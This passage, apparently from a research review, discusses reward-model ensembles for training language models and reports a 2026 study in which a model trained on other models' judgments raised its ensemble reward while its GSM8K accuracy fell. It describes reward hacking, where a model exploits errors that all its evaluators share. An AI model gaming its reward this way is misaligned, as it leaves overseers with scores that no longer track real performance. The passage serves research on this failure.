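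Later work has mostly reduced the computing resources that reward ensembles need, for example by sharing most of the network between members or averaging their parameters, as *UMM-RM* (2025) describes. Sharing more of the network seems unlikely to remove errors that the members have in common. Using several different evaluators has not been enough to remove them either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned from other models' judgments instead of correct answers. A group of evaluators gave a smoother reward than a single one, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved at first. With longer training, the group's reward kept rising while accuracy fell.
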